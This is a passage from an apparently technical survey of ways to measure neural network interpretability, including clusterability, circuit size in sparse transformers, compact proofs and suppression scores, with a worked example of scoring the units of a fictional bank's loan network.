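Filan and colleagues tested this indirectly by training networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one version, both images showed the same digit and the network had to identify it. In the other, the digits were independent and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so processing the two halves separately would help. After pruning, the n-cut for independent digits was 0.72 below that of the shuffled copies, compared with 0.11 for identical digits. The evidence from pictures of clothing is weaker, with gaps of 0.41 and 0.35.

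Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the clusters more directly. They divided each cluster by layer and compared every resulting group of units with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, using three measures:

- Importance is the drop in accuracy when they remove the group.
- Class coherence is the difference between the classes that lose the most and the least accuracy.
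- Input coherence is how strongly a single synthetic image can activate the whole group.

For each measure, they ranked the cluster's group against the random groups, converted its rank into a percentile p (low if the group did well), and averaged −log p over all groups in the network. A group that beats all 19 random groups contributes about 3.7 to this average, and one near the middle contributes about 0.7. The expected value for random groups is 0.98. These are the results when Hod and colleagues clustered whole networks by their weights:

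| Network | Importance | Class coherence | Input coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 0.49 | 1.72 |

The clusters contained more highly important groups than chance would produce. They mostly didn't specialize in particular classes, except in the CIFAR-10 network. Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters tend to perform coherent subtasks that aren't specific to one class, such as detecting a pattern that several classes share.

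However, a few very important groups can produce a high average even if the typical group is unremarkable. On average, removing a cluster's group did less damage than removing a random group in the small convolutional network and the CIFAR-10 network, but somewhat more in the fully connected network.

The evidence on input coherence is partly circular. Hod and colleagues clustered units by their weights and also by whether their activations rise and fall together, and a single image can activate units of the second kind at once. In the CIFAR-10 network, the activation-based clusters scored 2.34 and 2.67 for input coherence, compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for the weight-based clusters. The weight-based results are therefore more informative, although weaker.

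None of these measures requires a person to look at the inputs. Even input coherence uses only the activation the synthetic image produces, so a researcher could apply the same test to customer records. But the measures can only suggest which groups are worth studying. As Hod and colleagues acknowledge, they don't identify a group's task.

### Counting the weights of small networks

Another way to simplify a network is to remove as many connections as possible. In a 2020 Alignment Forum post, *Sparsity and interpretability?*, Böhm and colleagues tested whether this makes a small network easier to read. They trained a fully connected digit classifier with two hidden layers of 32 units and pruned it from 26,432 weights to 539. It still classified 90.5% of the test images correctly. They drew its whole calculation as a graph, but with 963 nodes and 1,173 edges, the graph was too dense to provide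 much insight.

The next version had far more weights but was easier to follow. Böhm and colleagues pruned only the later layers and drew each first-layer unit as a small image, with colours for positive and negative weights. The network kept 95% of its original weights and reached 93.5% accuracy, but the graph after the first layer was now small enough to trace by eye. It showed, for instance, that the output for the digit 2 was constant, so the network chose 2 only when the evidence for every other digit was weak enough.

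Böhm and colleagues conclude that the number of weights is probably not the best measure of interpretability, because thousands of weights shown as a picture can be easier to understand than a few hundred drawn as a graph. It also became less clear what each first-layer unit detected, even as the rest of the calculation became easier to follow.

First-layer weights can be drawn as pictures only when the inputs are images, but the graph does not require image inputs. Böhm and colleagues also pruned a network that had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its inputs are named quantities, and the graph showed that the network did not use the cart's velocity, although it still achieved the maximum score.

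The method was least useful for convolutional networks. One had 187 weights left after pruning, but the graph for a single output had 1,659 nodes because a convolutional layer reuses each weight at many positions. This weight sharing makes the full calculation harder to draw, although it also makes channels convenient to score with an activation map.

### The size of a circuit

A network too large to draw in full may still perform a particular task with a small circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use the size of these circuits to score language models trained on Python code. To make the models easier to understand, they forced most weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

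The score depends on 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. One is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, the researchers find a small circuit as follows:

1. They attach a switch to every node. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the list of numbers that passes between layers.
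2. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data.
3. An optimization procedure searches for the smallest set of active nodes that keeps the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.
4. They count the edges in the remaining circuit, meaning the nonzero weights between its nodes.

The model's score is the geometric mean of these counts over all tasks, and lower is better. If a model needs 9, 30 and 100 edges for three tasks, its score is the cube root of 9 × 30 × 100, which is 30. The ordinary average would be about 46, because the largest circuit would have more influence.

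The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted the training data equally well. Each circuit was sufficient for its task, because performance was preserved when everything outside the circuit was switched off, and necessary, because switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance.

Part of the difference may come from how the score counts edges. If a circuit in a dense model keeps ten neurons and ten of the channels they read from, all 100 weights between them count as edges. In a sparse model, most of these weights are zero by design, so the training method directly favours a good score, as it does with location instability.

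Gao and colleagues therefore also examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, so the model can close the string with the same type of mark.

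Another circuit determines whether the model closes one or two levels of brackets at the end of a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count, because the circuit led to a correct prediction about inputs that hadn't been used to find it.

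These examples are favourable cases, since the researchers chose circuits that looked simple. Even so, the string circuit uses only nine of the 41 edges of its four main components. The other edges connect these components to the rest of the network, and some nodes have additional meanings in ordinary code. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes. Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as a proxy that doesn't fully capture what people mean by interpretability.

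With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Increasing the total improves this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and says it is still a long way from explaining complex behaviour in the most powerful models.

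One possible solution is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with added layers that translate between their activations. In an early test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

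*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scores individual weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, unlike the weights of dense models such as Pythia-70m. The paper counts every zero weight as trivially interpretable. In a model where one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the zeros alone would make 99.9% of the weights interpretable, so the share among nonzero weights is more informative. The paper notes that one weight can contribute to several circuits in different ways, which is why it matters to score weights separately from tasks.

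### Proof length

A circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour on test examples may still fail on others. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use their understanding of a model to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs. If they understand the model well, the proof should be short and the guaranteed accuracy should be close to the model's true accuracy.

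The experiment used 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. They worked by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying the numbers they attended to. Each number received about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the input 10, 11, 12, 13, this gives 13 about 71% of the attention.

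A researcher can prove the model's accuracy without understanding it by running it on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses the model's structure to show that if the model is correct on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on related inputs with four. This reduces the number of cases to the order of 64³, or about 262,000. Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number receiving it. Each proof assumes that anything it doesn't account for has the worst possible effect.

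| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Computer operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Use the model's structure | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2.1 million | 8,000 |
| Same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2.1 million | 8,000 |

The number of operations measures the length of the proof. The last column shows how many numbers someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour after accepting the proof's assumptions about its structure. Gross and colleagues round both figures to powers of two. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and guarantees almost as much accuracy. Shortening the proof further, by a factor of only 16, lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 percentage points.

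Across the 102 types of proof tested, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Within some types of proof, the guaranteed accuracy was also higher for models that matched the simplified explanation more closely. This supports using proof length and guaranteed accuracy together to measure understanding, at least for these models.

But the score also depends on mathematical technique. The proofs in the last two rows of the table have about the same length and number of unexplained dimensions, yet one guarantee is twice as high as the other. A poor result may mean that the model is hard to understand, or that nobody has found a good proof yet. A network could be scored by its best known proof, but that score might improve without any change to the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation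 found by other means.

The method is also difficult to extend to larger models. When a researcher replaces several weight matrices with simpler versions, each replacement introduces a small error. These errors may largely cancel out in practice, but the proof has to cover the worst combination unless the researcher can explain why it doesn't occur. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was so large that the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small, in which case a network could be reliable and still have no compact proof.

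### Directions in the weights

Gross and colleagues confirmed their explanation of attention with singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each pattern pairs an input direction with an output direction, called singular vectors. In the matrix that controls attention between numbers, the strongest pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next. One of its vectors was nearly constant and the other rose steadily with the size of the number, so a person can read this part of the mechanism directly from the weights.

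Singular vectors are rarely this clear in larger models. In an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) found that most singular vectors they tested scored no better than those of random matrices. A random matrix is a useful baseline because a few of its singular vectors may look meaningful by chance.

### Suppressing what a network knows

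Researchers can also score a network by how well they can control it. In *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, Pope (2021) proposed measuring how much researchers can suppress individual facts in a language model. He based this on *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, which uses the model's gradients to find neurons associated with a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France. Changing these neurons' activations makes the correct answer more or less likely.

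If p is the probability of the correct answer before suppression and p′ the probability afterwards, the suppression score for a set of facts is

S = average of (p − p′) / p

Suppose suppression lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.36 for one fact and from 0.50 to 0.45 for another. The reductions are 40% and 10%, so the score is their average, 25%. Pope suggests training the same model with different architectures and settings and comparing the results. He describes the score more precisely as a measure of how well current interpretability techniques work on a model. A low score might mean that the model spreads a fact over many neurons or that the method chose the wrong ones.

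A high score also needs a control, because suppression may damage the model in general. If the same interventions lowered the probability of unrelated answers by 20% on average, only five points of the 25% would be specific to the chosen facts. In one of Wu, Lin and Weng's tests on audio networks, removing the neurons labelled with a sound affected results for other sounds about as much. Huang and colleagues found that explanations of language-model neurons were a poor guide to the neurons' causal role. A unit can therefore respond selectively to a concept without having a selective effect on the output.

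The result also depends on how a researcher removes a unit. Suppose a unit outputs 6 for customers with late payments and 5 for everyone else. Setting it to zero removes both the information about late payments and a nearly constant value that later layers may rely on. Replacing its output with the average removes only the information. Hod and colleagues effectively set units to zero, while Gao and colleagues use averages, so their results aren't directly comparable. Even averaging can create combinations of activations that never occur in normal use, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is not a perfect test of whether a circuit reflects the model's mechanism.

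Because the suppression score appears to be differentiable, Pope suggests that developers could train models to improve it. Ideally, a model would then store each fact in a few neurons that researchers can find. But he warns that training may improve the score without making the model more interpretable. For example, a model might route its final answer through a few easily suppressed neurons, while the way it arrives at that answer remains obscure. He therefore recommends checking the result with independent measures.

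Pope also predicts which training methods should help. He expects sparse connections to encourage a network to represent a concept with one neuron instead of many, which fits the later results of Gao and colleagues. He expects dropout to do the opposite. If training switches off 10% of neurons at random, a network must represent a concept with at least three neurons to keep it available 99.9% of the time.

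The existing evidence on dropout doesn't clearly support Pope's prediction, which he didn't test. Bau and colleagues found more object detectors in an AlexNet trained with dropout than in one trained without it, and Filan and colleagues found that dropout made fully connected networks more clusterable. But neither study measured how easily researchers could suppress a particular piece of knowledge, and a network could have many recognizable detectors and still contain several copies of each. A direct test would be to train the same language model with and without dropout and compare the suppression scores.

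## What a score for a fully connected or non-image network must measure

A fully connected network that processes customer records has no activation maps, but each hidden unit still has one activation per record. These activations are enough for a useful score if it measures more than how well a unit matches a description. Findings from other networks suggest seven requirements for such a score.

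| Requirement | Finding that motivates it |
|---|---|
| A justified basis | Rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer removed 80% of its unique detectors but no information |
| Concepts that users of the data already hold | Neurons in a film network perfectly matched rules about numbers of neighbours, which didn't explain why a film counted as action or romance |
| Agreement over examples, corrected for chance | In a sentence network, a formula that was true of most inputs had a higher IoU than the formula for the clear "nobody" neuron |
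| Prediction on new inputs | About a third of the words that fitted high-scoring explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons didn't activate the neuron |
| Causal effect on the output | In an audio network, removing the neurons labelled with a sound affected other sounds just as much |
| Coverage of the network's behaviour | A readable circuit for closing strings used only nine of the 41 edges of its main components |
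| Baselines | Features of large transformers with random weights scored about as well as those of trained ones |

Most of these findings come from networks for images, text or sound, so the list is a reasonable inference for tabular data but hasn't been tested as a standard for it. The following example applies the list to loan data, using a fictional bank, network and test results.

### Choosing directions and concepts

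A bank has a table of 10,000 loan applications with 12 columns, such as income, debt and late payments. It uses a network with two fully connected hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, to refuse applicants who seem likely to default. A researcher wants to score the 16 units in the last hidden layer.

The network sets negative values to zero separately for each neuron, which is a reason to start with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they have clear meanings. The researcher therefore also scores random rotations of the layer and directions found by an algorithm such as K-means. If the learned directions score much higher than the neurons, they are the better units to explain. The researcher counts each unit as active on the 5% of applications where its activation is highest, which keeps the IoU comparable between units.

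Before looking at any activations, the researcher asks loan officers which distinctions they use when reading an application. The answers might include "recent repayment trouble", "unstable income" and "short credit history". The researcher asks first because someone who has already seen what activates a unit can easily invent a concept to fit it. The choice of people matters too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that interpretability researchers may understand explanations that domain experts do not, and vice versa.

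The network may have learned something the officers have no name for, so a unit that matches none of their concepts is unexplained but may still be explainable.

### Measuring agreement

One unit is active on 500 applications. The officers define recent repayment trouble as at least two late payments in the past year, and 600 applications meet that definition. The unit is active on 300 of those, so the IoU is 300 / (500 + 600 − 300) = 0.375.

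If the unit and the concept were unrelated, they would overlap on about 500 × 600 / 10,000 = 30 applications, for an IoU of 30 / 1,070 = 0.028. Choosing the best match from many concepts raises this chance level slightly. Among 200 unrelated concepts of the same size, the best would overlap with the unit on about 44 applications, for an IoU of 0.04. A researcher can estimate the chance level for a real list of concepts by shuffling the unit's activations among the applications and repeating the whole search.

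Accuracy would be a poor measure here. The unit and the concept match on 9,500 of the 10,000 applications, since the unit is active and the concept applies on 300, and neither is true on 9,200. But a description that never applied to anyone would also be right 9,500 times, because the unit is inactive that often. In simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, every metric except recall could detect an overly broad description when units were active on more than 10% of inputs, but this unit is active on only 5%.

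The correlation between the two sets of yes-or-no labels is 0.52, compared with about 0 by chance. The researcher should also calculate the correlation with the unit's full activations, because reducing them to active or inactive discards information.

The mismatches help explain why the description doesn't fit the unit better. The unit is also active on 200 applications without repayment trouble. If many of these applicants recently opened several new accounts, the unit may respond to two concepts, and the description is too narrow. The unit is inactive on 300 applications with repayment trouble, so the description is also too broad. For example, the unit may respond to late payments only when debt is high.

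### Predicting activations on new applications

The description may fit the original applications partly by luck, so the researcher tests it on new ones. Ten loan officers each read 40 applications, half of which activate the unit, and use the description to judge which ones do. They are right 74% of the time. With another unit's description they are right 57% of the time, which is better than chance, perhaps because applications that activate any unit tend to look unusual. The correct description adds 17 percentage points to their accuracy. Barez and colleagues propose a similar measure, but compare people who have the explanation with people who have none.

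Given the overlap figures, an officer who applied the description perfectly would recognize 60% of the activating applications (300 of 500) and wrongly select 3% of the others (300 of 9,500), for an average accuracy of about 78%. But if the researcher chose the non-activating applications so that half of them showed repayment trouble, the same officer would score only (60% + 50%) / 2 = 55%. This harder test is better at exposing a broad description. Whoever publishes a score should say how they chose the non-activating examples, because the choice can change the result by more than 20 points.

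Yes-or-no questions also don't measure how strongly a unit is active. In DAME, Zhang and Wang's evaluation for sparse autoencoders, a language model uses an explanation to rank three examples with low, medium and high activation. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. Zhang and Wang tested DAME on 80 synthetic features by comparing each correct explanation with one that reversed medium and high activation. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, while tests based on yes-or-no answers did so for at most 22. Loan officers could rank three loan applications in the same way.

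Testing all 16 units with yes-or-no questions would take 6,400 judgements, or about 27 hours at 15 seconds each. A language model could make most of them, but the researcher would first have to check that its answers match the officers' on some of the units. Plausible substitutes for human judgement can fail this kind of check. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), a paper on feature visualization, measured how far the optimization path that produces a synthetic image strays from a straight line. This measure was almost uncorrelated with human interpretability scores (rank correlation 0.02), although a measure of linearity at the start of the path did predict them.

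A program that substitutes for human judges can also be too good at finding patterns. If it detects one that loan officers miss, its score will overstate how well the officers understand the unit. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports that its measures often outperformed the participants in its user studies, and concludes that such measures can be more reliable than people, which may be true for finding patterns.

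### Measuring the effect on decisions

A unit can have a clear meaning and still matter little. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that in a fully trained ResNet-50, removing the channels that responded most selectively to one class lowered accuracy less than removing random channels.

To measure the loan unit's effect, the researcher replaces its activation with its average and runs the network again. The network originally refused 420 of the 600 applicants with repayment trouble, and now it refuses 315. Barez and colleagues define a unit's necessity for a behaviour as

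necessity = 1 − performance after ablation / performance before ablation

which gives 1 − 315 / 420 = 0.25. Ablating other units in the same layer gives an average of 0.05, so this unit matters more than most for these refusals.

The effect should also be specific to applicants with repayment trouble. Barez and colleagues divide the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. Suppose the refusal rate falls by 17.5 percentage points for applicants with repayment trouble, 5 points for those with high debt and 2.5 points for those with low income. The specificity is then 17.5 / 25 = 0.70. The baseline, where all effects are equal, is 0.33 for three behaviours and 0.10 for ten.

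A small effect from removing a unit doesn't prove that the network ignores the concept. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that several units may carry the same information, so removing one changes little. Effects can also cancel out. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues in which removing class-selective units lowered accuracy for some classes and raised it for others, often leaving overall accuracy unchanged. The researcher should therefore also remove groups of units with the same label and measure accuracy for particular kinds of applicant as well as overall.

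### Measuring coverage

Suppose six of the 16 units pass the tests for agreement, prediction and effect. To find out how much of the network's behaviour they account for, the researcher replaces the output of each of the other ten units with its average. The network then makes the same decision as before on 86% of applications. The original network approves 80% of applicants, so a rule that approved everyone would agree with it 80% of the time. The six units recover (86 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 30% of the possible improvement over that rule. If six randomly chosen units recover 15%, half of the 30% doesn't depend on choosing units that people understand.

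Barez and colleagues also propose measuring coverage as the share of inputs on which ablating the chosen units has a meaningful effect. This share depends heavily on the cut-off for "meaningful". Ablating the six units changes the predicted risk of default by at least 5 percentage points for 38% of applicants, and by at least 1 point for 81%. The measure also counts an applicant as covered even if the ten unexplained units influenced the decision more. For both reasons, the 30% figure is more informative.

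### Comparing with baselines

The researcher repeats the agreement and prediction tests for three baselines. The table shows averages over all 16 units. In every row except the last, each unit is paired with its best-matching concept.

| | IoU | Officers' accuracy on new applications |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.30 | 70% |
| Untrained network | 0.18 | 63% |
| Trained network, rotated layer | 0.15 | 61% |
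| Trained network, shuffled explanations | 0.03 | 57% |

The shuffled explanations show that the descriptions contain information about the units. The rotated layer shows that neurons fit the officers' concepts better than random directions do, though learned directions might fit even better.

The untrained network is the most important comparison for tables, because many of the officers' concepts are close to single columns. With only 12 columns, some untrained units will give late payments a large weight by chance and so match "recent repayment trouble" fairly well. In this example, training accounts for only 0.12 of the average IoU of 0.30. An untrained network would probably find it harder to match concepts that combine several columns, such as "unstable income".

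### What an average can hide

Suppose the bank trains two versions of the network, and officers predict the units of both with an average accuracy of 70%. In version A, every unit scores 70%. In version B, 12 units score 75% and 4 score 55%, which is no better than with shuffled explanations. If those 4 units account for 60% of the total effect on refusals, weighting the average by effect lowers version B's score to 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 55% = 63% and leaves version A's at 70%.

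Real networks can differ in the same way. In Zimmermann and colleagues' survey of 835 image networks, the networks' average scores differed mostly because of their worst units.

Zhang and Wang found a smaller problem in sparse autoencoders. They divided each autoencoder's features into four groups by their average share of the total activation. For features in the group with the largest share, a language model put the three examples in the right order 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the other features. About 65% of the autoencoders showed a deficit for the top group. The gap is modest and was not significant for two of the seven types of autoencoder, but a plain average would not show it.

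An average can also hide a few highly interpretable units. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, most directions in a language model's weights were no more interpretable than random ones, but a minority scored much higher. Someone looking for one reliable unit to monitor would care about this minority, while someone auditing all the bank's decisions would care more about the least interpretable of the influential units. Publishing the full distribution of scores would help both.

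### A single number or several measures

A single number makes networks easy to rank and makes it harder for researchers to present only their best results. With seven measures, for example, a developer could highlight the two that favour its product. A single number also works well for comparing many versions of the same network when the data, concepts and tests stay the same.

But no single number is enough to answer all the questions in the loan example. The unit for repayment trouble has an IoU of 0.375, adds 17 points to officers' accuracy and accounts for 25% of the relevant refusals. An average of these values would have no clear meaning. Relying on one measure can also mislead, as von Rad and Seuffert showed with pruned networks that scored well on the MIS but classified images no better than chance. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that there is no reason to expect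 a single measure of interpretability, since there isn't one for predictive performance either. Researchers choose among accuracy, false positive rates and other measures depending on the application.

Different measures can also give opposite results. In the MIS survey, more accurate image networks tended to be less interpretable. SemanticLens found lower interpretability in vision transformers and in smaller, less accurate convolutional networks. The two studies examined different sets of networks, but someone who read only one study could draw the wrong conclusion about how accuracy and interpretability are related.

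Barez and colleagues recommend reporting five dimensions:

- Attribution faithfulness is how well a method's estimates of a component's importance match its measured effect.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified components explain.
- Stability is how little the findings change with random starting values, settings or rewordings of the input.
- Causal validity covers necessity, specificity and whether the components are sufficient for the behaviour.
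- Human interpretability is how much explanations help people predict or repair the model.

The researcher in the loan example could also check whether the score is stable. Suppose the IoU for repayment trouble is 0.25, 0.375 and 0.35 when the unit is counted as active on 2.5%, 5% and 10% of applications. Barez and colleagues measure sensitivity as the range divided by the average, which is 0.125 / 0.325 = 0.38. The researcher should also retrain the network from different starting values. If only one network in five develops a unit for repayment trouble, the finding describes that network rather than a general way of solving the task.

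Barez and colleagues call their framework, which they wrote mainly with language models in mind, a starting point. They acknowledge that its thresholds may be arbitrary and that measuring all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies. For a layer of 16 units, however, everything except the human tests would take little computation.

The best compromise is to report several measures but choose the main one in advance, according to the purpose. For the bank, the main measure could be the coverage of units that pass all the other tests, which is 30%. This is still a single number, but a unit must do more than match a concept to count toward it.

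### Training a network to score well

Some researchers want to use interpretability scores as training targets. Leavitt and Morcos tested this with class selectivity, a simple score that is easy to include in training:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. (The original formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) If a loan unit averages 4 for defaulters and 1 for everyone else, its SI is 3 / 5 = 0.6.

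Leavitt and Morcos added the average class selectivity index (SI) to the training objective of convolutional image classifiers, as either a reward or a penalty. In a ResNet-18 trained on 200 classes of small images, even the weakest reward for selectivity significantly reduced accuracy, and the strongest reduced it from 51.6% to about 25%. Penalizing selectivity until the average SI fell from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. Accuracy was still about the same as in ordinary training when the average SI was 0.12.

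A score for individual channels would miss any selectivity the networks had kept along other directions, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations of channels. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they changed little. They also compared the networks' activations using a method that ignores rotations. Networks trained with the penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so the penalty had done more than rotate the activations.

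This is good evidence that rewarding a plausible unit score can damage a network. It doesn't show that every kind of interpretability does so, because class selectivity is a narrow measure. A unit that detects curved edges is easy to understand, but it would have low selectivity because it responds to images of many classes. The bank's network has only two classes, so maximum selectivity would make every hidden unit a detector for either "default" or "no default". Each unit would be easy to name, but the units wouldn't explain why the network refused anyone.

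Other training methods can improve one aspect of interpretability and worsen another. SemanticLens reports that dropout made concepts clearer but more redundant, while a sparsity penalty improved interpretability overall. A score that measured only clarity would have missed the added redundancy.

Sparsity doesn't always help either. Zimmermann and colleagues' human study of nine networks found that sparsely active units were no easier to understand. Zhang and Wang found that autoencoders with fewer active features per input tended to concentrate more of the activation in their dominant features. An autoencoder can also meet a sparsity target by splitting one concept among several features, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In one autoencoder, a feature for "the" was active on 316 tokens and another for possessive words such as "whose" on 57, with only seven tokens in common. Each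 feature looks specific, but adding either one's direction to the network had nearly the same effect on the output, so they don't represent two separate concepts.

Optimizing for a score doesn't always distort the result. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searched directly for explanations of individual predictions that would do best on one measure, then tested them on four others. The explanations came first on one of these and remained competitive on two more. This is only mildly reassuring, because all the measures are based on the principle that changing important inputs should strongly affect the prediction. The search also changed only the explanations, whereas training on a score changes the network itself.

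The safest check is to judge the trained network by measures that were not part of its training objective. Suppose the bank rewards its network for matching the officers' concepts, and the average IoU rises from 0.30 to 0.60. This could happen if most units copy the concepts while a few unexplained units determine the decisions. If the coverage of the understood units also falls from 30% to 10%, the officers can explain fewer refusals even though they can name more units.
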